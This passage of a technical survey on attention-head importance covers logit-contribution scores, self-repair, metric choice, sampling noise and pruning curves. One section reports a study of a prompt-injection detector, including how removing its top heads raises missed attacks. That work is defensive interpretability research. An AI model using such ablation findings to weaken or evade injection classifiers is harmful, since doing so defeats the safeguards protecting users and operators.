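*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) used this projection to find heads that retrieve information from long texts. An established score gives a head credit when its largest attention weight falls on a token in the relevant sentence and the model generates that same token next. This works for copying, but not when the answer requires an inference. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. A head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki", but it would get no credit because the tokens differ.

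The new score starts with the contribution of each source position j to the logit of the answer token:

φ_j = A_ij × (u · W_O v_j),

where u is the answer token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The sum over all positions is the head's direct effect on the answer's logit, apart from the final rescaling. Gema and colleagues illustrate the formula with two heads that both read from "Eiffel Tower". One gives it a weight of 0.30 but writes at a right angle to the answer's direction, so its contribution is about 0. The other gives it a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3.

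The score then compares the relevant sentence with the rest of the text. If the sentence has m tokens and the whole text has N, it is

(sum of φ_j inside the sentence) − m/(N − m) × (sum of φ_j elsewhere).

In another of their illustrations, a sentence of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7, and all the other tokens together contribute 58.3. A typical stretch of 12 other tokens contributes 58.3 × 12/2,988 = 0.23, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The subtraction cancels the contribution of a head that favors the answer token regardless of which tokens it attends to. The final score averages over the questions the model answered correctly.

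To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and asked 800 new questions. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, which compares the model's answer with the right one on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads:

| How they chose the 50 disabled heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
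| Logit contribution | 0.000 |
| Attention weights only, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Token matching, scored on copying tasks | 0.292 |
| Token matching, scored on inference questions | 0.337 |
| Random | at least 0.358 |

Disabling 50 heads also reduced performance to nearly zero in four of the other five models, and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B. The damage to Qwen3-8B was fairly specific, since recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed close to normal.

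The third row of the table differs from the second only in leaving out the projection, so comparing them shows how much it helps to measure what heads write. The projection helped clearly in three of the six models and made little difference in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage, lowering ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the logit-contribution score. Part of the advantage over token matching therefore comes from the comparison with the rest of the text.

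Gema and colleagues call their intervention mean ablation, but it differs from the mean ablation described earlier. They replaced each head's query with an average query and left its values and output matrix unchanged. The head then spreads its attention almost evenly but still writes to the residual stream. The test therefore shows that the model depends on these heads attending selectively, which is not quite the same as depending on their output.

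One objection is that the result is circular, because disabling heads that make the answer more likely will necessarily make it less likely. Gema and colleagues respond by disabling the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from other parts of the text. Performance stayed close to normal. But as they note, a head can also get a negative score by reading the relevant sentence and lowering the answer's logit. Disabling such a head should not hurt performance, so the control only partly answers the objection.

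The score measures only a direct effect, so it misses a head's influence through later layers. Gema and colleagues therefore also ran activation patching on two of the models, which took roughly a hundred times as much computation. The two methods' top-10 lists shared only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that the top heads matter as a group, but that the list does not identify individually essential heads.

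### An influence score for a classifier

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combine the direction of a head's output with a measure of its size. They studied a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injections, which are texts meant to make a language model ignore its instructions. For each input, a head's influence score is

Δ × C × α.

Here Δ is the projection of the head's output onto the difference between the "injection" and "benign" directions, so a positive value favors "injection". C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share among all attention layers.

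The shares depend on how close an output z is to the total r that it helps to form:

proximity = max(‖r‖ − ‖z − r‖, 0),

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, suppose three heads write (3, 0), (2, 3) and (−1, −1), which add up to (4, 2). The first two each have a proximity of 3, so each gets a share of one half. The third has a proximity of 0 because it points away from the total, and its influence score is therefore 0 as well. Removing it would still change the layer's output, so the score can miss heads that oppose the others.

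Bouger and colleagues tested the score on 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. They removed the six top heads for correctly detected attacks and, separately, the six top heads for correctly accepted benign prompts. For comparison, they also chose six heads by projection alone and by contribution alone. The F1 score in the table combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, and a negative number of extra false alarms means that there were fewer:

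| Top heads for | Chosen by | Extra missed attacks | Extra false alarms | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | Influence score | 257 | −50 | 0.014 |
| Detected attacks | Projection alone | 161 | −32 | 0.009 |
| Detected attacks | Contribution alone | 117 | −8 | 0.007 |
| Accepted benign prompts | Influence score | 138 | 9 | 0.009 |
| Accepted benign prompts | Projection alone | 273 | −47 | 0.015 |
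| Accepted benign prompts | Contribution alone | 130 | 8 | 0.009 |

For detected attacks, the influence score found the heads whose removal did the most damage, causing the classifier to miss about 2.6% of all attacks. For benign prompts, removing the heads chosen by projection alone lowered F1 the most, because the classifier missed more attacks. Removing the heads chosen by the influence score added the most false alarms, but only 9 among about 20,000 prompts, one more than with contribution alone.

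Bouger and colleagues attribute the small effects to redundancy among the heads. They did not test removing random sets of six heads, so it is unclear how much of the damage would have come from removing any six. Removing heads chosen by contribution alone, the measure here closest to an output norm, did less damage than removing those chosen by the combined score in the first test and about the same in the second.

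## Why the effects of single heads do not add up

In the four-head example, removing head A costs nothing and removing head B costs nothing, but removing both costs 4 points. The interaction between two heads is the effect of removing both, minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone:

I_AB = E_AB − E_A − E_B = 4 − 0 − 0 = 4.

For C and D the joint effect is 2 and the single effects are 3 and −1, so their interaction is 0.

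A positive interaction means that each head can at least partly compensate for the other's removal. Interactions can also be negative. Suppose one head finds a name, another copies it to the output, and the model scores 3 points only if both are present. Removing either head, or both, lowers the score by 3 points, so the interaction is 3 − (3 + 3) = −3.

The same comparison works for larger groups. For the four first-layer heads in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the single-head scores add up to just over half of the joint damage.

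### Static redundancy and self-repair

A positive interaction can come from static redundancy, where two heads always write the same information and later layers need only one copy. Removing one head does not change the other's output. A positive interaction can also come from self-repair, where a later component changes its output when an earlier one is removed.

Performance alone does not show whether A and B are two copies or a main head A with a backup B that contributes only when A is missing. The term for A and B can be written as 4[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)], which fits two copies, or equivalently as 4a + 4b(1 − a), which fits a main head and a backup. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare B's output before and after removing A. If the heads are in the same layer, B cannot be a backup for A, because both read the residual stream before either writes to it.

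Static redundancy also needs a nonlinear step somewhere. If two heads each add 2 to a logit difference and nothing else changes, removing both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is 0. The same heads can interact strongly when the metric is accuracy, because the lead of 2 from either head alone may be enough for the right answer.

Self-repair takes two forms, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model where the removed component normally writes 2. In the first form, which they call erasure, a later component normally writes −2 and changes to 0 after the removal, so the output stays at 0. In the second, the later component normally writes 0 and changes to 2, so the output stays at 2. The total effect of the removal is zero in both cases. They reserve the term "self-repair" for the second form, but later papers use it for both.

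### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known backup heads. The researchers traced how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task and found a circuit of 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The researchers removed all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages over prompts that had the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5% from its normal value of 3.56.

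They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affect the output, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the wrong name. A search for interacting pairs could easily miss such a group, because removing any two heads leaves many others that can supply the name.

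Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training caused self-repair. But the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may contribute in GPT-2.

### Repair after removing a whole attention layer

McGrath and colleagues replaced one attention layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts, and compared every later layer's direct effect before and after. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the replacement, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

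When a middle layer was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the loss best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from feed-forward layers, but attention layers contributed a larger share when an earlier layer was removed.

### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

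Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single heads while the models read ordinary text. They used resample ablation on Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, in most cases over a million tokens, and defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

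If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. When they removed a head, the rest of the model made up for part of the lost effect on average for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes this repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They doubt that any single mechanism explains all this.

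People who search for circuits can usually still find the most important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and would stay near the top even with a large fractional error in their scores. Borderline heads are the ones at risk of being misclassified. But the IOI result shows that repair can be nearly complete on a narrow task.

### The share due to normalization

Some self-repair involves no head or neuron at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

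change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half the loss.

The measured repair depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on every selected token with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resample ablation. Zero ablation therefore causes some of the repair measured with it.

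Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalization at around 30%. They measure this as a share of the head's direct effect, with each token's value capped between 0 and 100%, but in their discussion they describe it as a share of the self-repair. The two shares can differ. If a head's direct effect is 1 logit, total repair is 0.6 logits and normalization supplies 0.3, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair. They recommend treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

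The rest comes from later heads and feed-forward neurons. The last feed-forward layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases a single one of them made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most for more than 16% of the tokens tested.

### Less repair in larger models

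Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair on the IOI task in six Pythia models. In each, they zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the removal while holding selected backup heads at their original outputs, and again while also holding two copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to produce. A negative fall means that the logit difference rose:

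| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired | Fall, backup heads held | Fall, both kinds held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 | 1.02 |

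The three smaller models made up for the whole loss, and the two largest made up for about a third of it. So the same direct contribution can get an ablation score near zero in a small model and a substantial one in a large model.

In the 410M model, most of the repair came from the copy-suppression heads, which had less to suppress once the retrieval heads were gone. The 12B model has much less suppression that can be lifted in this way, but its backup heads still matter. The net change in the other heads' direct contributions was only 0.07 logits, yet holding 34 of those heads fixed made the fall 0.30 logits larger. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel in the net figure.

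The repairing components can also replace each other. In the 1B model, one backup head supplied most of the repair, but holding it fixed made little difference while the copy-suppression heads were free to change. Holding the backup head and the copy-suppression heads fixed together produced a fall of 0.82.

Normalization accounted for 14% of the repair in the 410M model and 18% in the 12B model. These shares are lower than 30%, but they come from one task and zero ablation of several heads at once. The evidence for the decline with size also comes mainly from one model family and templated prompts. Training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the IOI task increased the self-repair of one name mover.

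### Whether backup heads switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are coupled to the main components all along, and that ablation only reveals the coupling. The word "backup" suggests instead a head that stays idle until another fails. An ablation is a single large step, so it cannot show whether a component switches on only after a failure or also responds steadily to smaller changes.

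They therefore changed the signal gradually. In GPT-2 small, they moved the outputs of two name movers from their values on one IOI prompt toward their values on the same prompt with the names exchanged. The dose λ is 1 for the original outputs, 0 for the midpoint, where the outputs no longer favor either name, and −1 for the full exchange. If a later head responds steadily, its contribution to the answer should follow a straight line:

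contribution = constant + γλ.

A negative slope γ means that the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. Seven of the ten known IOI heads in later layers fit such a line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a copy-suppression head. The slopes of the seven backup name movers in the test added up to only −0.32, and two of them were too close to zero to count as a response.

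Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and the lines predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch within that range, but ablations often fall outside it. For one of the two name movers, mean ablation fell outside the range on 40% of prompt pairs, and the response stops following the line out there.

The researchers also tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false, using individual neurons and other small components. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, compared with the earlier 30%. Much of this gap probably arises because exchanging a component's value need not shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does. In models where two components carried the answer, small changes to both at once moved the later components by more than the sum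 of their responses to each change alone. When only one changed, the other still carried part of the signal.

### Fixed heads and adapting heads

So far, the model's weights have stayed fixed. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that importance can mean something different if the other heads can also learn. The paper is mainly about transformers that balance brackets, which can solve the task with very different attention patterns, but an appendix discusses two findings that seem to conflict. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT and found that the most important head in a layer usually had no recognizable function. Voita and colleagues found that most heads that survived pruning did have one.

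Wen and colleagues conjecture that the results differ because the experiments define importance differently. The BERT experiments kept the other heads fixed, while the pruning experiments let them adapt through further training. Wen and colleagues consider the second approach more practical, because ordinary training does not prepare a model to lose a head. But the surviving heads can change function during the further training, as they did in the translation model.

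"Fixed" here refers to the weights. Even with fixed weights, later heads compute new outputs when their input changes, and this is how self-repair happens. The scores therefore fall into three groups:

| What the other heads may do | Scores |
|---|---|
| Keep their original outputs | Direct effect, logit contribution |
| Compute new outputs with the same weights | Single-head ablation, first-order scores, integrated gradients, Shapley values, linear fits to random removals, gates trained with frozen weights |
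| Learn new weights | Gates trained together with the weights |

Gates trained with frozen weights are a partial exception, because the other heads' weights stay fixed but their gates can still open or close. The table leaves out attention entropy, confidence and output norm because computing them does not require removing a head.

### How each method scores a backup head

Suppose that B is an imperfect backup, which writes nothing while A is present and recovers 3 of the 4 points when A is missing. The pair's performance is then 4a + 3b(1 − a). Removing A costs 1 point, removing B costs 0 and removing both costs 4, so the interaction is 3. The methods give these scores:

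| Method | A (main head) | B (backup) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 4 | 0 |
| Single-head ablation | 1 | 0 |
| First-order score | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gates, penalty on open heads | 4 | 0 |
| Gates, penalty on closed heads | 2 | 2 |

A head's gate score is the highest penalty at which training still selects that head, to keep in one case and to remove in the other. If training can also change the weights, the formula no longer predicts the result, because training could turn B into a full replacement for A.

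Single-head ablation understates A and misses B. The direct effect gives A its full 4 points but also misses B. Attention statistics might detect B, since a real backup head can attend to the right name even when it isn't needed. Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text, so a head that appears to be only a backup on one task may have a regular role elsewhere.

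Whether B counts as important depends on the purpose of the score. B contributes nothing to the intact model, but an engineer who plans to delete A needs to know about B. Wang and colleagues test for such heads by removing a chosen set of other heads, then measuring the effect of removing one more. B scores 3 on this test if A is already gone. Every head in their circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value when tested this way. However, they removed different sets for different heads, so the results show that each head can matter under some conditions but don't provide a common scale for ranking them.

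## How the metric and the input data change a ranking

Two researchers who remove the same head in the same way can still give it different scores if they measure different quantities or use different inputs. Either difference can also change which heads rank highest.

### One head under five metrics

Suppose a model chooses between two names, and a head adds 2 to the logit difference. On one prompt the right name leads by 6, and removing the head cuts the lead to 4. On another prompt it leads by 1, and removing the head puts it 1 behind. With a logit difference of d, the right name has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives these scores:

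| Metric | From 6 to 4 | From 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in log-probability | 0.016 | 1.0 |
| Fall in probability | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| KL divergence | 0.011 | 0.46 |

Only the logit difference gives the head the same score on both prompts, so the choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Suppose the head works only on prompts like the first, while another head adds 1 to the logit difference on prompts where the right name leads by 0.5. The logit difference ranks the first head higher, by 2 to 1, but log-probability ranks the second higher, by 0.5 to 0.016. Accuracy can miss an effect altogether. In Huang's arithmetic test, the model got every sum wrong, so its accuracy could not fall.

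Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. A head adds a vector to the residual stream, which shifts the logits by roughly the same amount however confident the model already is. A head that raises the logits of all names equally also has no effect on the logit difference. That is useful for finding the heads that determine which name the model predicts, but pruning a head that raises all names equally may leave a model that no longer predicts a name at all.

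The logit difference can also be misleading when a researcher restores a head's original output in a run on an altered prompt. In that run, the wrong answer usually has the higher logit, say by 3, so the logit difference is −3. An intervention that breaks the model may make both answers equally likely, and the change from −3 to 0 looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, since extra metrics take little extra computation once the model has run.

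### Which heads each metric finds

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared three metrics in small language models. They ran the model on an altered prompt, restored one head's output from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original behavior returned. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the number of heads detected:

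| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second mention of the repeated name altered | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| IOI, both names in the first clause altered | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Greater-than | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Completing Python documentation | 7 | 2 | 3 |

In all four tests, the logit difference detected every head that probability did. KL divergence detected only one head that the logit difference missed, in the greater-than task.

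Probability is an especially poor metric for finding harmful heads. In the first test, the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03 on the altered prompt, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a drop of 0.027, and restoring one known harmful head lowered the probability by only 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005. Probability then detected neither of the two harmful heads, but the logit difference could still detect them.

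Ordinary ablation has the opposite problem. If the intact model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, removing a harmful head can raise that probability by at most 0.01.

The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because each metric has its own cutoff. One or two very large effects increase the standard deviation, which can push other heads below the cutoff without changing their order. Zhang and Nanda also tested only restoration and left the comparison with the other direction to future work.

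The choice of which words to alter also affected which heads were detected. Using the logit difference, the first IOI test detected seven heads and the second detected five, with only three in common. The second test detected all three name movers, but the first detected only one. Zhang and Nanda think that changing different words traces different information through the model, and they recommend trying several alterations.

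*Weight Patching* (2026) later found closer agreement between metrics. It scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on one task, using both KL divergence and the similarity between internal vectors, and the same heads stood out under both. The evidence is a pair of heatmaps, which do not show how closely the full rankings matched.

Metrics that divide by a small number can produce misleading rankings. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) discusses a score that divides a head's attention to relevant documents by its attention to irrelevant ones. If the attention to irrelevant documents is close to zero, the score can be arbitrarily high even though the head barely attends to either. For example, a head with attention of 0.001 to relevant documents and 0.00001 to irrelevant ones scores 100, so it ranks above a head with 0.5 and 0.05, which scores 10.

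### The same task on different text

Michel and colleagues found a correlation above 0.5 between ablation effects on two test sets with quite different kinds of text. The translation model was tested on news articles and on MTNT, a collection of noisy online comments. BERT was tested on the two validation sets of MNLI, one from the same sources as the training data and one from other sources. The heads with the largest effects tended to be the same on both sets.

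That correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the scores are. If noise made up half the variance in each set of scores, the correlation would be about 0.5 even if every head's true effect were the same on both kinds of text. But a few heads with large effects can also produce a correlation of 0.5, even if the two rankings of the remaining heads are unrelated. The result is good evidence that some heads matter on both kinds of text, and weaker evidence about the rest of the ranking.

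### Fourteen tasks in a 66-billion-parameter model

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared rankings across much more varied tasks. They tested OPT-66B, which has 4,608 heads, on 14 tasks such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt and no further training. Ablating every head would have taken too much computation, so they used the gradient score of Michel and colleagues.

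The head rankings for every pair of tasks were positively correlated, but some only weakly. With no examples in the prompt, the reading task ReCoRD had a rank correlation of 0.13 with each of two common-sense tasks, COPA and Winogrande. All the correlations were statistically significant, but with 4,608 heads, even a correlation of 0.04 is significant at the 1% level.

Yet 71% of the heads in ReCoRD's top 30% were also in COPA's top 30%, and 76% were in Winogrande's, compared with 30% expected by chance. This overlap is hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of 0.13. If two rankings share 71% of their top 30% and are otherwise in random order, their correlation is about 0.37. The lower value means that the tasks partly reverse the order of the heads within the top group, the rest, or both.

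Bansal and colleagues also pruned the model for one task using another task's ranking. Removing up to half of the heads barely changed accuracy on COPA, Winogrande or ReCoRD with any of the rankings they tested. When they removed 70%, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande fell sharply with the ReCoRD ranking. The gap between rankings was smaller with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five.

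On MathQA, a new task, a ranking averaged over all 14 tasks gave accuracy within 1 to 2 points of MathQA's own ranking. The averaged ranking transferred less well to LAMBADA. At 70% pruning, ReCoRD did better with the averaged ranking than with its own, so a task's own ranking is not always the best one for it.

The number of examples in the prompt also changed how the heads ranked. For the same task, the average rank correlation was 0.39 between the rankings with zero and one example, 0.37 between those with zero and five, and 0.41 between those with one and five. One reason may be that examples give the model something to copy from. The heads that mattered with examples were generally better at finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, which is part of what induction heads do. But Bansal and colleagues do not report how well two rankings agree when only the sample of questions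 changes, so some of the difference may be noise.

### Heads for particular languages

Held and Yang found that their Shapley rankings were similar across languages, except for Swahili. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for heads that matter mainly for one language. Their score, LAHIS, modifies the gradient score so that only inputs on which the head helps count:

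score = average over inputs of max(0, −∂L/∂g),

where L is the loss and g is the head's gate, set to 1. The head in the earlier example, whose removal raises the loss by 2 on one input and lowers it by 2 on another, scores 1, half as much as with the formula of Michel and colleagues. A head that always does harm scores 0.

Liu and colleagues computed the scores for three models, Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, using Wikipedia text in seven to ten languages per model. They first looked for heads that ranked highly in every language. In Aya, about 1% of all heads were in the top 4% for every language. In Llama, about 5% of all heads were in the top 19% for every language.

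Disabling these shared heads lowered the average score for summarizing news from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads changed the scores by less than a point. Some of the damaged models' summaries were repetitive or nonsensical, so these heads seem to support language in general.

They then took the top 2% for each language, left out the shared heads, and measured perplexity after disabling the rest:

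| Model and language | Intact | Random heads disabled | Language's own heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama, English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Llama, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |
| Mistral, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

In all three models, English had the smallest relative increase of any language tested. Disabling a language's own heads nearly always hurt that language more than the others. This is better evidence of specialization than the comparison with random heads, because the high-scoring heads were mostly in the lower layers and the random ones could come from any layer. Leaving out the shared heads also makes the remaining sets more specific by design.

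### Heads that matter on few inputs

A researcher who scores heads on a mixed dataset may miss heads that specialize in a few inputs. Suppose removing one head lowers the metric by 5 on 1% of inputs and has no effect on the rest, so its average effect is 0.05. A head with an effect of 0.1 on every input ranks higher, although the first head's effect is 50 times as large on the inputs it affects.

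The average is also unreliable in a small sample. A sample of 100 random inputs has a 37% chance of including none on which the first head matters, and the head then scores 0. If the sample includes three such inputs, the head scores 0.15 and ranks first.

Scoring each type of input separately solves the problem if the researcher knows the types in advance. Otherwise, the researcher can square the effects before averaging and then take the square root. This gives the first head a score of 0.5 and the second 0.1, but it gives more weight to outliers and noise.

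Effects in real models vary between inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effects of individual connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the average effect. When they estimated the effects with gradients, it was often larger than the average.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selected heads separately for each of 32 questions. The selections covered 89 to 99 different heads in total, compared with 175 to 186 for random selections. The selections therefore had many heads in common, but no single question's selection included the whole set.

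### How many examples are enough

If the standard deviation of a head's effect across inputs equals its average effect, 100 independent inputs give a standard error of 10% of that average. This is precise enough to identify a head that scores far above the others, but not to order heads whose scores differ by a few percent.

Studies of heads that retrieve information suggest that a few hundred examples can be enough to find the highest-scoring heads. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) scored 576 heads on 500 examples and then on random subsets of them. The rank correlation with the full set was 0.964 for 100 examples and 0.995 for 400, and with 400 the top 5% of heads were the same. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because each smaller sample is part of the full set.

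In *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026), the top eight heads of one layer matched the final selection after 100 examples from one dataset and 250 from another. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads* provides a stricter test by comparing the heads selected from two independent samples. On average, seven of the eight heads were the same. When a head changed, its scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.80 with those of its replacement.

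Méloux and colleagues found much less stability when they selected whole circuits with gradient-based methods. They bootstrapped 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original with replacement. The average overlap between two circuits (connections in both divided by connections in either) was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

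These results concern connections, not whole heads, and some of the circuits had fewer than ten connections, so changing one could greatly reduce the overlap. But selecting heads with a cutoff has the same problem. If the last head selected scores 0.101 and the first one rejected scores 0.100, a tiny change in the data can swap them.

Mean ablation adds another source of sampling noise, because the average itself comes from a limited number of examples. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit reproduced the model's behavior better as they used more examples to compute the averages. The earlier linear example shows why. If a head's output has variance σ², replacing it with an average of k random outputs does expected damage of

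σ² + σ²/k.

With k = 1 this is 2σ², the score for resample ablation. As k grows, it approaches σ², the score for mean ablation.

### Random seeds and fine-tuning

Scoring heads on more examples cannot remove differences that come from training. Liu and Chen (2023), in *Picking the Underused Heads*, fine-tuned the language model BART-large to summarize dialogues, using three combinations of random seed and learning rate. The heads' gradient scores differed between runs, so they averaged the scores and looked for heads that were consistently high or low in their layer.

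Removing the highest-ranked heads from the trained model lowered its ROUGE-L score from 49.69 to 48.04, while removing the lowest-ranked lowered it only to 49.46. The averaged ranking was therefore informative, but Liu and Chen do not report a correlation between the runs.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned BERT on nine tasks, using five random seeds for each. They pruned heads and feed-forward blocks by gradient score while keeping at least 90% of the original performance, then compared which heads survived across seeds. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.15 to 0.32.

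Prasanna and colleagues explain that most heads have similarly low scores, so pruning could remove any of them with about equal success. This also helps explain why the retrieval heads looked much more stable. Those studies selected a few heads at the top of the ranking, while the cutoff for pruning falls among the many heads with similar scores. Learned gates also vary between seeds, even when the model's weights are frozen.

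Training a model from scratch with a new seed creates a more basic problem, because the fifth head of a layer in one model may not correspond to the fifth head in another. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures and matched each head to the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of another model.

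In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Longer prompts reduced the similarity, and training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, increased it. In deeper layers, the worst-matched heads tended to be more important than others in their layer. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns rather than importance rankings, but their results suggest that some of the heads a model depends on most may have no close equivalent in a retrained copy.

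## Testing rankings by removing or keeping many heads

Engineers rarely prune only one head, and researchers usually select a group of heads to study, so the common test of a ranking removes many heads together. The researcher removes heads starting from the lowest-ranked and plots the model's performance against the number removed. With a better ranking, it should be possible to remove more heads before performance drops. Keeping only the top 10 of 144 heads is the same test as removing the bottom 134.

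In the four-head example, f is 6 with every head in place. The scores from earlier sections give these curves, with ties broken alphabetically:

| Score | Removal order | One removed | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | D, A, B, C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | D, A, B, C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Absolute gradient | A, B, D, C | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Gates, penalty on open heads | D, B, C, A | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

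The gate scores give the best possible result at every size, but they don't accurately measure the importance of single heads. A and B are interchangeable, but A scores 4 and B scores 0. A also ranks above C, even though removing C from the full model lowers performance by 3 points and removing A doesn't lower it at all.

This can happen because the curve measures what each head adds to the heads ranked above it. A adds 4 points to an empty model, C adds 3 to A, B adds nothing to A and C, and D takes away 1. A ranking therefore does well on this test if its top heads work well together, and a duplicate belongs near the bottom even if it is as useful as the head it duplicates. The size of the scores doesn't affect the test. Single-head ablation gives A a score of 0 and the Shapley value gives it 2, but both methods rank the heads in the same order, so their curves are identical.

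Some researchers remove the top-ranked heads first and look for a fast drop. This tests whether the model can do without those heads, not whether they are enough on their own, and it can favor a different ranking. For example, removing C, the top head by single-head ablation, lowers f to 3, while removing A, the top head by gate score, leaves f at 6.

### The pruning curves of 2019

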